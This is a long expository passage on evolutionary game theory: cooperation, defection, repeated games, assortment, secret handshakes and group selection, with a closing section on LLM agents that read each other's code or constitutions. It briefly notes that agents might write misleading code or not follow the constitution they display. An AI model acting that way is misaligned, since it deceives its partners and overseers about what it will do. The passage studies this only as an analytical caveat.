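Even in a large population, selection can favor players who give up some payoff to reduce an opponent's by more, if each player competes only with its current opponent. Chalub and Souza simulated about 42,000 players of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 20 euros and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. After each encounter, the player with the higher payoff replaced the other. Refusing an offer of 4 euros could therefore help a player, because it gave up 4 while its opponent lost 16. Generous proposers died out first, followed by players who accepted low offers. The survivors offered at most 10 euros and refused anything below 10 or an even higher minimum, so two of them could agree only on an equal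 split and otherwise got nothing.

Chance also matters in finite populations. Suppose that one player of a new strategy appears in a population of N. If payoffs made no difference, the strategy would eventually take over with probability 1/N, so biologists say that selection favours it if its probability of taking over is higher than that. *Environment-dependent payoffs in finite populations* (Xu, Zhang and Xie, 2013) states the one-third law, which applies when the population is large and payoffs affect reproduction only slightly. Under this law, selection favours the new strategy if it would earn more than the old one when a third of the population plays it.

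Hawks earn more than Doves as long as their share is below V/C, so under the one-third law, selection favours a single Hawk among Doves if V/C is above 1/3. Chalub and Souza chose a resource worth 3 and a cost of 10, which puts the stable share at 0.3, just below the threshold. In a large population of N players, a single Hawk is therefore less likely to replace all the Doves than it would be by chance alone, which is a probability of 1/N. In their calculations for small populations, the same Hawk's probability is above 1/N, so the one-third law understates how well Hawks do when there are few players.

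It is less clear how much this matters in nature. Chalub and Souza call the evidence on aggression and population size scarce. Members of small populations are often close relatives, who tend to be less aggressive towards each other, and this may cancel the effect.

### Efficient stable strategies and stable altruism

Some ESSs are efficient. Bourgeois, the convention of fighting only as the owner, is an ESS that avoids the whole cost of fighting. Another example comes from the Stag Hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. In the version on SIUE's university course page *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory*, two stag hunters earn 3 each and two hare hunters earn 1 each. When a stag hunter meets a hare hunter, the stag hunter earns 0 and the hare hunter earns 2.

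Hunting stag is an ESS, because a hare hunter who joins a population of stag hunters earns 2 while they earn 3. The mean payoff is 1 + 2p² when a share p hunts stag, so it is highest when everyone does. But hunting hare is also an ESS, with a mean payoff of only 1. Selection raises the mean to 3 if more than half the population hunts stag at the start, and lowers it to 1 if less than half does.

Altruism can be stable under other conditions. Cooperators lose in the donation game because they and the defectors receive help equally often. They can do better if more of the help goes to them, for instance because partners meet repeatedly and stop helping those who defect, or because cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. Broom and Křivan also list reputation, punishment and competition between groups among the mechanisms that can sustain cooperation. Each act of helping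 still reduces the giver's payoff by c, but cooperators earn more overall than defectors if the share of encounters in which they receive help exceeds the defectors' share by more than c/b, which is one third in the example.

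## Repeated encounters: cooperation becomes possible but not secure

When the same two players meet repeatedly, a cooperator can stop helping a partner who doesn't help in return. The best-known strategy of this kind is Tit for Tat, which helps in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, recount how it won a computer tournament in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had game theorists' programs play each other for 200 rounds. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, note that Tit for Tat never defects more often than its partner, so it can't outscore anyone in a single match. The tournament's format helped it because the winner was the program with the highest total over all matches.

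Players must not know which round is the last. If they did, they would defect in it, since nobody could retaliate. They would then have no reason to help in the second-to-last round either, and so on back to the first. Suppose instead that after every round another one follows with probability 0.9, which makes ten rounds on average. With b = 3 and c = 1 as before, the payoffs for a whole encounter are:

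| Payoff to | Against Tit for Tat | Against a permanent defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 20 | −1 |
| Permanent defector | 3 | 0 |

Two Tit for Tat players help each other every time and earn 2 per round. A permanent defector receives help once and then nothing.

### A threshold of one in eighteen

Let x be the share of Tit for Tat players, and suppose that everyone else always defects. The average payoffs are:

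Tit for Tat: 20x − (1 − x) = 21x − 1

Permanent defector: 3x

Tit for Tat earns more when 18x is greater than 1, so it spreads once its share exceeds 1/18, or about 5.6 per cent. Below that share it declines, because its users lose 1 to each defector and meet each other too rarely to make up for it. In a population of 1,000 defectors, 56 Tit for Tat players would have to appear at about the same time.

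Tit for Tat does better than constant defection only if its share of the population exceeds c/((b − c)(n − 1)), where b is the benefit a cooperator gives its partner, c is the payoff it gives up, and n is the average number of rounds. If b = 3c, this threshold is 1/198 for 100 rounds. With fewer than 1.5 rounds it exceeds 1, so Tit for Tat can't resist defectors.

If these are the only two strategies, both are ESSs. Everyone earns 20 in one stable population and 0 in the other. Repetition has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, the game in which hunting stag and hunting hare are both stable but everyone earns more when all hunt stag.

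### Which outcome a noisy population reaches

Under the replicator equation, the starting mix determines which of the two outcomes the population reaches. But in a finite population with continuing mutation, enough players will eventually change strategy at the same time to carry the population across the threshold, in either direction. The outcomes can then be compared by how much time the population spends in each. A state is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not shrink to zero as mutations become very rare. Volij (2001, *In defense of DEFECT*) traces this concept to Dean Foster and Peyton Young.

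Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, analysed a finite population in which more successful strategies spread and mutations keep occurring. If a game has two strategies, each the best reply to itself, the population eventually spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant one, which earns more when half the population uses each. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, reached the same conclusion for such games.

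In the ten-round game, random mutation favours cooperation. When half the population plays each strategy, Tit for Tat earns 9.5 and permanent defection earns 1.5. In a population of 30 defectors, two or three simultaneous mutants are enough to make Tit for Tat the better choice, whereas about 28 are needed to move the population back to defection.

The worse convention wins if help is less valuable and encounters are shorter. Suppose that help is worth only 1.5 to the partner, still costs 1, and that encounters last four rounds on average:

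| Payoff to | Against Tit for Tat | Against a permanent defector |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 2 | −1 |
| Permanent defector | 1.5 | 0 |

Tit for Tat is still an ESS when permanent defection is the only other strategy, but it now earns more than defection only if over 2/3 of the population plays it. In an evenly divided population, it earns 0.5 and permanent defection earns 0.75. Among 30 players, about ten mutants can end cooperation, and restoring it takes about 20. If each player switches by accident with a probability of one in ten, exactly ten accidental switches in the same period are about 3.5 billion times as likely as exactly 20. The population therefore spends almost all its time in permanent defection, where everyone earns 0 instead of 2.

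Making cooperation more rewarding doesn't necessarily lower the threshold. Adding 100 to every player's payoff against a Tit for Tat partner would leave it at 2/3, because defectors would gain the 100 too.

This long-run prediction can take a very long time to come true. In a population of 3,000, about 1,000 players would have to switch at once to end cooperation, so over any period we could observe, the starting point may matter more than risk dominance.

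The prediction also depends on how players revise their strategies. Suppose the 30 players meet in pairs once per period, and then all copy the strategy that has just earned the most on average. If two Tit for Tat mutants happen to meet, they earn 2 each while everyone else earns 0, so the whole population copies them. Ending cooperation takes at least five defectors, because with fewer, Tit for Tat players still earn more on average. The population settles on the efficient convention under this rule because fewer mutants are needed to start cooperation than to end it.

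### How defectors get in after all

Comparing two strategies leaves out the unconditional cooperator, who helps whatever the partner does. Adding it to the ten-round game gives these payoffs:

| Payoff to | Against Tit for Tat | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a permanent defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Permanent defector | 3 | 30 | 0 |

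As long as nobody defects, Tit for Tat players and unconditional cooperators behave identically and earn the same, so selection favours neither and the share of unconditional cooperators can grow by chance. If that share is y, the first defector earns 3(1 − y) + 30y, which is more than 20 once y exceeds 17/27, or 63 per cent. Defectors can't invade a population of Tit for Tat players directly, but they can invade indirectly once a harmless variant, unconditional cooperation, has become common enough.

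Defectors who enter the population don't always take over. Let x now be the share of Tit for Tat players and z the share of defectors. Tit for Tat earns 20 − 21z, which exceeds the mean payoff of 20(1 − z) − 18xz by z(18x − 1). While there are defectors, Tit for Tat therefore spreads if its share is above 1/18, whatever the mix of the other two strategies.

If a fifth of the population plays Tit for Tat when the first few defectors arrive, then under the replicator equation the defectors rise to about 30 per cent by exploiting unconditional cooperators and then die out, leaving Tit for Tat at about 69 per cent. But if drift has reduced Tit for Tat's share to below 1/18 before the defectors arrive, they take over and everyone's payoff falls to 0. Drift this large is much more likely in a small population, since one unconditional cooperator among N players has a 1/N chance of replacing all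 the others by drift.

Occasional defectors can protect cooperation, because an unconditional cooperator loses 10 in each encounter with one, while a Tit for Tat player loses only 1. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2025) describes a similar effect from a lasting minority of defectors, in a model that combines reputation, punishment and passing on help to new partners. Unconditional cooperators can drift into a population consisting only of reciprocators, but a mixture of reciprocators and defectors keeps them out.

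Sometimes the first step doesn't require chance. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) points out that Tit for Tat is more sophisticated than unconditional cooperation and may therefore reduce the payoff of players who use it. If remembering the partner's last move lowers the payoff by 0.1 per encounter, Tit for Tat players earn 19.9 among themselves, while an unconditional cooperator earns 20. Selection then replaces Tit for Tat, which kept defectors out, with unconditional cooperation.

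A population of defectors can also return to cooperation indirectly. García and van Veelen's example begins with Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner. It always defects against permanent defectors, so it can spread among them by drift. A second mutant helps in the first two rounds and then copies its partner. Against Suspicious Tit for Tat, it loses 1 in the first round and earns 2 in each later one, for a total of 17 over an average of ten rounds. It would lose about 2 among permanent defectors alone, but it can invade once roughly a tenth of the population plays Suspicious Tit for Tat.

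### Why no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no pure strategy, meaning one that doesn't randomise, can be an ESS in this game. This cast doubt on Axelrod's argument that reciprocal cooperation is likely to evolve when individuals interact repeatedly.

One reason is that a strategy for a repeated game includes responses to situations that may never arise. A mutant that differs only in those responses does exactly as well as the incumbent, so the incumbent satisfies neither ESS condition. Permanent defection, for example, isn't an ESS because Suspicious Tit for Tat ties with it in every pairing.

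Many strategies do satisfy a weaker requirement, neutral stability, under which a rare mutant may do as well as the incumbent but not better. García and van Veelen showed in *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) that if another round is likely enough, every equilibrium has a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage. The population can therefore leave any equilibrium, cooperative or not, even if the incumbent strategy is neutrally stable.

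Their 2018 simulations followed this process in populations of 512 and 1,024 players. The players played a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus 1 added to every payoff, for four rounds on average. Each strategy was a finite automaton, a machine whose current state determines its action and how it reacts to the partner's move. Mutations could add, delete or change states, and there was no upper limit on the number of states. The populations moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. García and van Veelen argue that more sophisticated strategies can't end these cycles, and that the level of cooperation depends more on which kinds of mutants appear than on how sophisticated the strategies are.

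A model with few strategies can overstate cooperation. García and Traulsen simulated 20 players and found this effect with the trio of Tit for Tat, unconditional cooperation and permanent defection. Two of these three strategies start by cooperating, which gives cooperation an advantage when mutations introduce each strategy equally often. When García and Traulsen included every strategy that responds to the partner's last move, cooperation was noticeably but only modestly less common.

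### When mistakes favour efficient strategies

Under other assumptions, selection removes inefficient strategies from the repeated game. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) proved such a result in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games* for players who occasionally make mistakes and care almost as much about later rounds as about the present one.

Maskin (2009) explains the idea in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, using our example's payoffs per round. He considers a strategy that alternates between helping and defecting, and defects forever once anyone breaks the pattern. Two players who use it earn 2 and 0 in turn, an average of 1. If nobody makes mistakes, no rare mutant can do better, because breaking the pattern leads to permanent defection. Strategies with longer stretches of defection can be stable in the same way, with average payoffs as close to 0 as we like.

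If players sometimes make mistakes, the pattern eventually breaks by accident. A mutant can behave exactly like the incumbents until then, and afterwards help once as a signal. If its partner helps too, both continue to help and earn almost 2 per round. If the partner defects, the mutant loses 1 in that round and defects from then on. Mutants therefore do about as well against incumbents as incumbents do, and much better against each other, so they invade.

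The theorem generalizes this argument. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if mistakes are rare enough and players patient enough, every stable strategy earns nearly 2 per round. Maskin's definition of stability requires only that no rare mutant does better. A second theorem proves that such strategies exist.

Tit for Tat isn't one of them. After a single mistake, two Tit for Tat players take turns defecting until someone makes another mistake, and their average payoff falls from 2 to 1. A sturdier strategy, known as "win-stay, lose-shift", helps in the first round and afterwards helps only if both players did the same thing in the previous round. If one player defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to helping.

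Win-stay, lose-shift also prevents unconditional cooperators from spreading by drift and making the population vulnerable to defectors. After a mistake by either player, a win-stay, lose-shift player keeps defecting against an unconditional cooperator, who keeps helping and loses 1 per round. Unconditional cooperators therefore earn less than the incumbents. A permanent defector receives help only every second round and averages 1.5, less than the incumbents' 2. If help were worth only 1.5, however, the defector would average 0.75 and the incumbents 0.5, so sustaining cooperation would require a longer punishment.

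Mistakes alone don't rule out defection. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that, when mistakes are always possible, a pure strategy can be an ESS if it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Permanent defection meets this condition, because helping a partner who will never help back is always a loss.

The outcome depends on how patient the players are. A mutant loses 1 by signalling and can recover it only by meeting another mutant. In a game of fixed length, a small enough group of mutants can't recover the loss, just as Tit for Tat can't invade the ten-round game from below 1/18. With 1,000 rounds, that threshold falls to about 1/2,000. Fudenberg and Maskin's original theorem applies in the limit where players barely discount the future, so a one-off loss of 1 hardly matters.

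Even with patient players, the theorem doesn't guarantee efficiency in every game. Maskin gives an example in which two players earn 2 each, although they could earn 5 in total by acting differently. If either departs from this inefficient routine, the deviator earns 1 and the other earns 4 from then on. Since this punishment already produces the highest possible total, a mutant can't offer its partner anything better after a mistake, and the inefficient routine survives.

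### When simplicity breaks the ties

Binmore and Samuelson (1992), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, reached an efficiency result without assuming that players make mistakes. Their players choose finite automata and care first about their average payoff in an endlessly repeated game. If two automata do equally well, they prefer the one with fewer states. The paper found that, under a modified definition of evolutionary stability, only outcomes with the highest total payoff can last. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means cooperation in almost every round.

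Tit for Tat fails here too, because it has two states and an unconditional cooperator needs only one. A two-state automaton can avoid this if it uses both states when it meets a copy of itself. Suppose it defects at first, switches to helping once its partner has also defected, and goes back to defecting if its partner later stops helping. Two such automata defect once and then always help each other. An unconditional cooperator never triggers the switch and so receives no help, which means a rival can no longer gain by dropping the state used to punish.

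This result depends heavily on how the definition weighs simplicity. Binmore and Samuelson first compare average payoffs across the whole population, including encounters with rare mutants, and consider the number of states only if the payoffs are equal. Volij applies the standard ESS conditions, under which having fewer states outweighs any advantage in the rare encounters with mutants. Permanent defection is then the only ESS.

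Volij's proof also uses an indirect invasion. For any automaton with several states that might be stable, he constructs a twin of the same size that makes the same moves against it but doesn't respond to its partner's moves. The twin can enter the population by drift. Permanent defection can then invade, because it does at least as well against the twin as the twin does against itself and has only one state.

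*Supergames played by finite automata with finite costs of complexity* (Cooper, 1996) gives each state of an automaton a small but real cost, instead of using the number of states only to break ties. Binmore and Samuelson's result then no longer holds. Volij reports that neutrally stable strategies in this model can come close to any average payoff between the payoffs from mutual defection and full cooperation.

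The theorems on cycles and those on efficiency are compatible because they treat ties differently. Boyd and Lorberbaum's result concerns play without mistakes, where punishments may never be used and strategies that differ only in those punishments earn the same payoff. García and van Veelen's indirect invasions begin with such ties. Mistakes trigger the punishments, so strategies that punish differently earn different payoffs. Binmore and Samuelson instead break ties in favor of the simpler strategy.

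How long cooperation lasts in a population therefore depends partly on how often players make mistakes. If mistakes are extremely rare, an unconditional cooperator among win-stay, lose-shift players has only a tiny disadvantage. In a small population, drift can easily outweigh that disadvantage, and unconditional cooperators may again become common enough for defectors to exploit.

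## Meeting one's own kind, recognition and competition between groups

Cooperators can do well even in one-off encounters with partners they know nothing about, if they meet each other more often than they would by chance. This often happens when players interact with relatives, neighbours or people who learned from the same teacher. Biologists call this assortment and measure it by r, the amount by which using a strategy raises the chance that one's partner uses it too. When r is 0, players meet at random, and when r is 1, they meet only their own kind. When siblings interact, r is 1/2 for a trait inherited from a parent.

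In a population of S, a rare player of T now meets another T player in a fraction r of its encounters. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, generalise the ESS conditions to this case. Ties aside, S resists T if

E(S,S) > (1 − r)E(T,S) + rE(T,T)

With assortment, E(T,T) counts with weight r, rather than only breaking ties. When r is 1, the condition becomes E(S,S) > E(T,T), so selection favours the strategy that gives the higher payoff when everyone plays it. At lower values of r, a stable population can still be inefficient.

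Alger and Weibull consider random meetings unrealistic for most human interactions. Meetings would be random only if the contacts through which a new behaviour spreads were unrelated to who later interacts with whom.

### Hamilton's rule

In the donation game, let x again be the share of cooperators. A cooperator's partner is also a cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector's partner is one with probability (1 − r)x. The average payoffs are:

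Cooperator: b(r + (1 − r)x) − c

Defector: b(1 − r)x

Cooperators earn rb − c more than defectors, so they spread if rb is larger than c. This is Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton used in 1964 to explain altruism between relatives. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation needs r above 1/3. Among siblings, where r is 1/2, cooperators earn 0.5 more than defectors in every mix and take over, and the mean payoff rises to 2. If r is 0.3, defectors earn 0.1 more and the mean falls to 0, though more slowly than before.

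When players met at random, the benefit b had no effect on selection. It matters when players tend to meet their own kind, because defectors then receive help less often than cooperators do. But only a fraction r of the benefit affects selection. Among siblings, where r is 1/2, selection eliminates help worth less than twice its cost, although everyone would gain if all gave help worth more than its cost.

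Taylor and Nowak (2007), in *Transforming the dilemma*, study mechanisms that let cooperation evolve in a Prisoner's Dilemma. One is assortment, which changes the game that selection effectively acts on. With r = 1/2, the shares of cooperators and defectors change as if players met at random in a game where a cooperator earns 2 against a cooperator and 0.5 against a defector, while a defector earns 1.5 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector. In that game, cooperating earns more than defecting against either type.

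In other Prisoner's Dilemmas, cooperation increases gradually with assortment. Alger and Weibull give an example in which mutual cooperation pays 5 each, mutual defection pays 3 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 7 while the cooperator gets 2. Everyone defects if r is at most 1/4 and cooperates if it is at least 2/3. In between, the stable strategy is to cooperate with probability (4r − 1)/(1 + r). Siblings (r = 1/2) would cooperate two thirds of the time and earn 4.56 on average, less than the 5 they would earn by always cooperating.

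### Hawk-Dove among relatives

Suppose that everyone plays Hawk with probability p and a rare mutant plays it with probability q. Against the others, the mutant gains (q − p)V/2 more of the resource than an equal share and loses pqC/2 through injury. When it meets its own kind, neither gets more than the other, and each loses q²C/2. Weighting these encounters by 1 − r and r gives the mutant's average payoff:

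V/2 + (1 − r)[(q − p)V − pqC]/2 − rq²C/2

If the mutant plays Hawk slightly more often than the others do, its payoff changes at a rate of (1 − r)(V − pC)/2 − rpC. At the stable probability this rate is zero, which gives

p = (V/C)(1 − r)/(1 + r)

With V = 4 and C = 6, raising r from 0 to 1/3 lowers the probability of playing Hawk from 2/3 to 1/3. The share of encounters that lead to fights falls from four in nine to one in nine, and the mean payoff rises from 0.67 to 1.67.

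With assortment, unlike in random meetings, the mean payoff depends on whether each individual mixes Hawk and Dove or always plays one of them. If each always plays one, the stable share of Hawks is V/C − r/(1 − r), or zero if that is negative.

| Assortment, r | Hawk probability if individuals mix | Mean payoff | Share of pure Hawks | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
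| 1/3 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.17 | 1.78 |
| 1/2 | 0.22 | 1.85 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Two pure Hawks always fight when they meet, whereas two relatives who each play Hawk a third of the time rarely both attack. Assortment therefore harms pure Hawks more, and in this example it eliminates them once r reaches 0.4.

### The secret handshake

If cooperators can recognise each other, they don't have to meet more often than chance. In *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, Robson (1990) considered games with several ESSs that have different payoffs. He introduced a mutant that gives a costless signal and checks whether its opponent gives it too. The mutant plays the more efficient strategy if the opponent gives the signal, and the population's old strategy otherwise.

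In the donation game, such a "secret handshake" mutant defects against ordinary defectors and cooperates with anyone who gives the signal. The table also includes a mimic, who gives the signal but always defects.

| Payoff to | Against a handshaker | Against a mimic | Against an ordinary defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handshaker | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Mimic | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary defector | 0 | 0 | 0 |

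The first handshaker in a population of defectors earns 0 like everyone else. Once there are several, they earn 2 whenever they meet each other and lose nothing to the defectors, so they spread, slowly at first, and the mean payoff rises towards 2. But if a mimic then appears, who gives the signal but doesn't help, it earns 3 from each handshaker. Mimics take over for the same reason that defectors replace cooperators, until everyone gives the signal, nobody helps and the mean payoff is back at 0.

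Wiseman and Yilankaya's *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* analyses this sequence with a signal that lowers the sender's payoff. This makes it harder for handshakers to get started. If signalling lowers the payoff by 0.1, they need more than 5 per cent of the population to do better than defectors. It also makes the next attempt possible, because once only mimics are left, a defector who doesn't signal gets 0.1 more than they do and spreads. A new group of handshakers can then invade. Wiseman and Yilankaya proved that in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with such signals, cooperation still occurs for a positive share of the time as mutations become very rare.

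In a Stag Hunt, the handshake can end the inefficiency permanently. In a population of hare hunters, handshakers hunt stag with those who signal and hare with those who don't. With the same payoffs as before, handshakers earn 3 with each other and 1 with the hare hunters, who also earn 1 with each other. A mimic who signals but hunts hare earns 2 with a handshaker, less than the 3 that handshakers earn with each other, so mimics can't invade.

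In the Prisoner's Dilemma, unlike the Stag Hunt, a player gains by exploiting a partner who cooperates. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an ESS, and players who use the signal to find each other and cooperate can be exploited by a cheat who sends it and defects. In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag is stable once it is common, so the signal only has to raise the share of stag hunters above half the population.

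Even in the Stag Hunt, the signal has to be new. If hare hunters already give it by chance, handshakers try to hunt stag with them and earn 0. The two kinds of signaller then play an ordinary Stag Hunt with each other, and handshakers do better only if they are the majority of the signallers.

Players might instead judge a partner by past conduct, which is harder to fake than a signal. Heller and Mohlin (2015) let players observe limited information about each partner's past actions. They found that cooperation can be evolutionarily stable in some types of Prisoner's Dilemma, but that defection is stable however much players observe. This is probably because a rare mutant meets almost only defectors, so it either defects and ends up with a record like theirs, or cooperates and loses payoff.

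### When selection acts on preferences

The players so far follow fixed rules. Many economists instead assume that players do what they prefer, and that their payoffs determine how far their preferences spread. Selection need not favour players who care only about their own payoffs.

Players can sustain cooperation if they can see each other's preferences. Suppose some players prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting their partner, but would rather defect than be exploited. They can cooperate with each other and defect against selfish players, so a selfish newcomer among them earns 0 while they earn 2. Their preference works as a secret handshake that selfish players cannot fake. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) proved in *Evolution of Preferences* that when players observe preferences perfectly, a stable outcome must be efficient. As in Robson's argument, newcomers to an inefficient population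 can act like the residents when they meet residents and do better among themselves.

If preferences are private, the residents treat a selfish newcomer like anyone else, and it earns 3. Dekel and colleagues showed that if meetings are also random, stable play is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so the inefficiency of the Prisoner's Dilemma returns.

Alger and Weibull kept preferences private and added assortment. Their central result concerns a type of player they call *homo moralis*, who chooses x to maximise

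(1 − κ)E(x,y) + κE(x,x)

where y is the partner's strategy. E(x,y) is the player's own payoff, and E(x,x) is what everyone would earn if they all did the same. The weight κ is the "degree of morality", which is 0 for a selfish player. In the donation game, cooperating instead of defecting changes this sum by κb − c, so *homo moralis* cooperates if κb exceeds c. This is Hamilton's rule with morality in place of relatedness.

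Alger and Weibull argue that selection favours a degree of morality equal to the amount of assortment. When κ equals r, the sum above is the average payoff of a rare mutant who plays x among residents who play y. The residents choose the strategy that maximises it, so a mutant can at best match them. Selfishness is unstable if *homo moralis* with κ equal to r would behave differently from selfish individuals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2, this happens only when r exceeds 1/4, because both types defect below that point.

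A morality of this kind differs from concern for the partner. If the partner in a Stag Hunt hunts hare, a player with κ = 1/2 gives hunting stag a score of 1.5, half of the 3 that everyone would earn if they all hunted stag. It gives hunting hare a score of 1, so it hunts stag. An altruist who adds half the partner's payoff to its own gives stag a score of 1 and hare a score of 1.5, so it hunts hare too.

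The *Homo moralis* result may be less general than it first seemed. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the central theorem and a way to repair it. The result also fails if players can settle on mixed equilibria or on equilibria in which partners act differently. With mixed equilibria, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. In the donation game, *Homo moralis* and an altruist who gives the partner's payoff a weight of κ both cooperate when κb exceeds c, so the game can't be used to distinguish them.

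### Programs that read each other's code

Mimics succeed because giving a signal doesn't commit them to any behaviour. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes open-source games, in which players submit programs instead of actions, and each program receives its opponent's source code before it acts. The players are in a program equilibrium if neither could gain by changing only their own program.

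A simple program for the donation game compares its own code with its opponent's and cooperates only if the two are identical. Such programs earn 2 from each other and 0 from defectors, so they can invade a population of defectors, as handshakers can. A mimic would need exactly the same code, and would then cooperate too. Any other program receives no help from them and earns at most 0 against them.

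This kind of recognition doesn't guarantee efficiency. Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman (2010), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk*, show that if players observe strategies with certainty, an equilibrium can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee themselves alone. Consider a program that helps its exact copies only half the time and never helps anyone else. In a population of these programs, each earns 1 on average. A better program that enters gets no help and earns at most 0, so the inefficient population is stable. A secret handshake can't undermine it, because handshakers must pass for residents when they meet them, and these residents detect any difference. In the model of Dekel and colleagues, newcomers could avoid the penalty for being different by acting like the residents.

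Comparing code character by character is also fragile, because two programs that would behave identically don't cooperate if a variable name differs. Theorists have therefore studied programs that cooperate when they can prove that the opponent will cooperate, or when the opponent is similar enough to them. If each program instead simulates the other to see what it does, neither ever reaches a decision.

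Reading code for what it does requires that players reveal their code, that the revealed code is the code that runs, and that the reader can predict behaviour from it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested the last requirement on large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on text and able to read and write code. They gave the models 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would help an unconditional cooperator in all ten rounds. The best model, o4-mini, was right in about 88 per cent of cases, and in 84 per cent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless one. Programs that involve chance were harder to judge.

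Cooperation can last even if agents sometimes misread their partners. Suppose cooperators judge each partner correctly with probability a, and help those they take for cooperators. When cooperators are common, they earn 2a, while a rare defector earns 3(1 − a). They therefore resist defectors if a is above 0.6, or above 0.75 if help is worth 1.5 instead of 3. When cooperators are rare, they do worse than defectors because they sometimes help defectors by mistake. With 88 per cent accuracy, they need to make up about 8 per cent of the population before they do better. Real accuracy may also be lower than in the test if opponents write code to mislead its readers. Experiments with LLM-written programs have begun to explore this possibility.

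### Rules that partners can read

An AI agent's preferences may be written in plain language. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) models agents with a "constitution", a short list of principles that guides their decisions, and notes that designers can choose whether an agent's partners can read it. His agents run farms that grow either barley or hops, so they must trade to make beer. Each agent gives a share s of its beer to humans and uses the rest to take over vacant farms, so giving slows its spread.

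Agents who give and trade with everyone lose out to selfish agents. Refusing to trade with selfish partners helps only for a time, because agents who give but trade with anyone can let selfish agents invade, just as unconditional cooperators let defectors invade in the repeated game. Adding a rule against partners who trade with anyone only moves the problem to the new rule, because nothing penalises agents who drop whichever rule is last.

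The chain has no last rule if agents reject everyone who lacks their own rule, including this requirement itself. A rare mutant then finds almost nobody to trade with. But these strict enforcers still give away part of their beer. If they give away half, selfish agents multiply faster than enforcers once a third of the population is selfish. In a finite population with rare mutations, it therefore takes fewer mutants to end giving than to restore it. Chassang's formula implies that a population of ten agents would spend 512 times as long in the selfish state as in the giving one, and the ratio grows with the population.

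He proposes "pragmatic" enforcers, who give, and exclude others, only while they form a large majority. Otherwise they act like selfish agents. In a model with pragmatic enforcers and selfish agents, and with suitable thresholds, the population spends at least half its time with everyone a pragmatic enforcer who gives.

Chassang also simulated 100 farms for 100 rounds, using an LLM, gpt-6-luna, to make the decisions and revise the constitutions. All agents began with a principle of returning about half their beer to humans, except that pragmatic enforcers would return less if their partner didn't share.

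| Initial constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Total given to humans | Total beer produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives, trades with anyone | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Gives, rejects selfish partners | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
| Strict enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 |

Giving declined over time in all four cases. Strict enforcers gave humans a larger share than agents who rejected only selfish partners did, but hardly more beer. This was because they turned down so many trades that production fell by 17 per cent. The model's stability results also depend on agents following the constitution they show, which Chassang acknowledges would be hard to verify.

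### Competition between groups

Cooperators can do worse than defectors in every group and still do better overall. This can happen, for example, when two large groups of equal size play the donation game only among their own members, and cooperators make up four fifths of one group and one fifth of the other.

| | Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
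| Group A | 80% | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Group B | 20% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both groups together | 50% | 1.04 | 0.96 |

Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators in each group. But most cooperators live in Group A, where members receive more help, so cooperators earn more on average across both groups. This advantage doesn't last if the groups stay separate, because defectors gradually take over each of them. For cooperation to persist, something has to keep producing groups with many cooperators.

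In *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006), selection between groups arises when groups split. Individuals with higher payoffs reproduce faster, and their offspring join the same group. When a group reaches its maximum size n, it may split, with its members divided at random between two new groups. Another group then disappears, which keeps the number of groups at m. By chance, some of the new groups consist mostly or entirely of cooperators. These groups grow faster and split more often, although defectors still do better within any mixed group. Selection between groups is a by-product of individual reproduction in this model, whereas breeders who select whole groups of animals do so deliberately.

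If groups rarely split and payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, selection favours cooperation when

b/c > 1 + n/m

according to Traulsen and Nowak. Small groups help because chance makes them uniform more quickly, and having many groups helps because each split then displaces a smaller part of the population. With b = 3 and c = 1, groups of up to 10 members need more than five groups in total. If help is worth only 1.5, they need more than 20. As with Hamilton's rule, b > c is not enough, so selection can still eliminate help that would benefit everyone.

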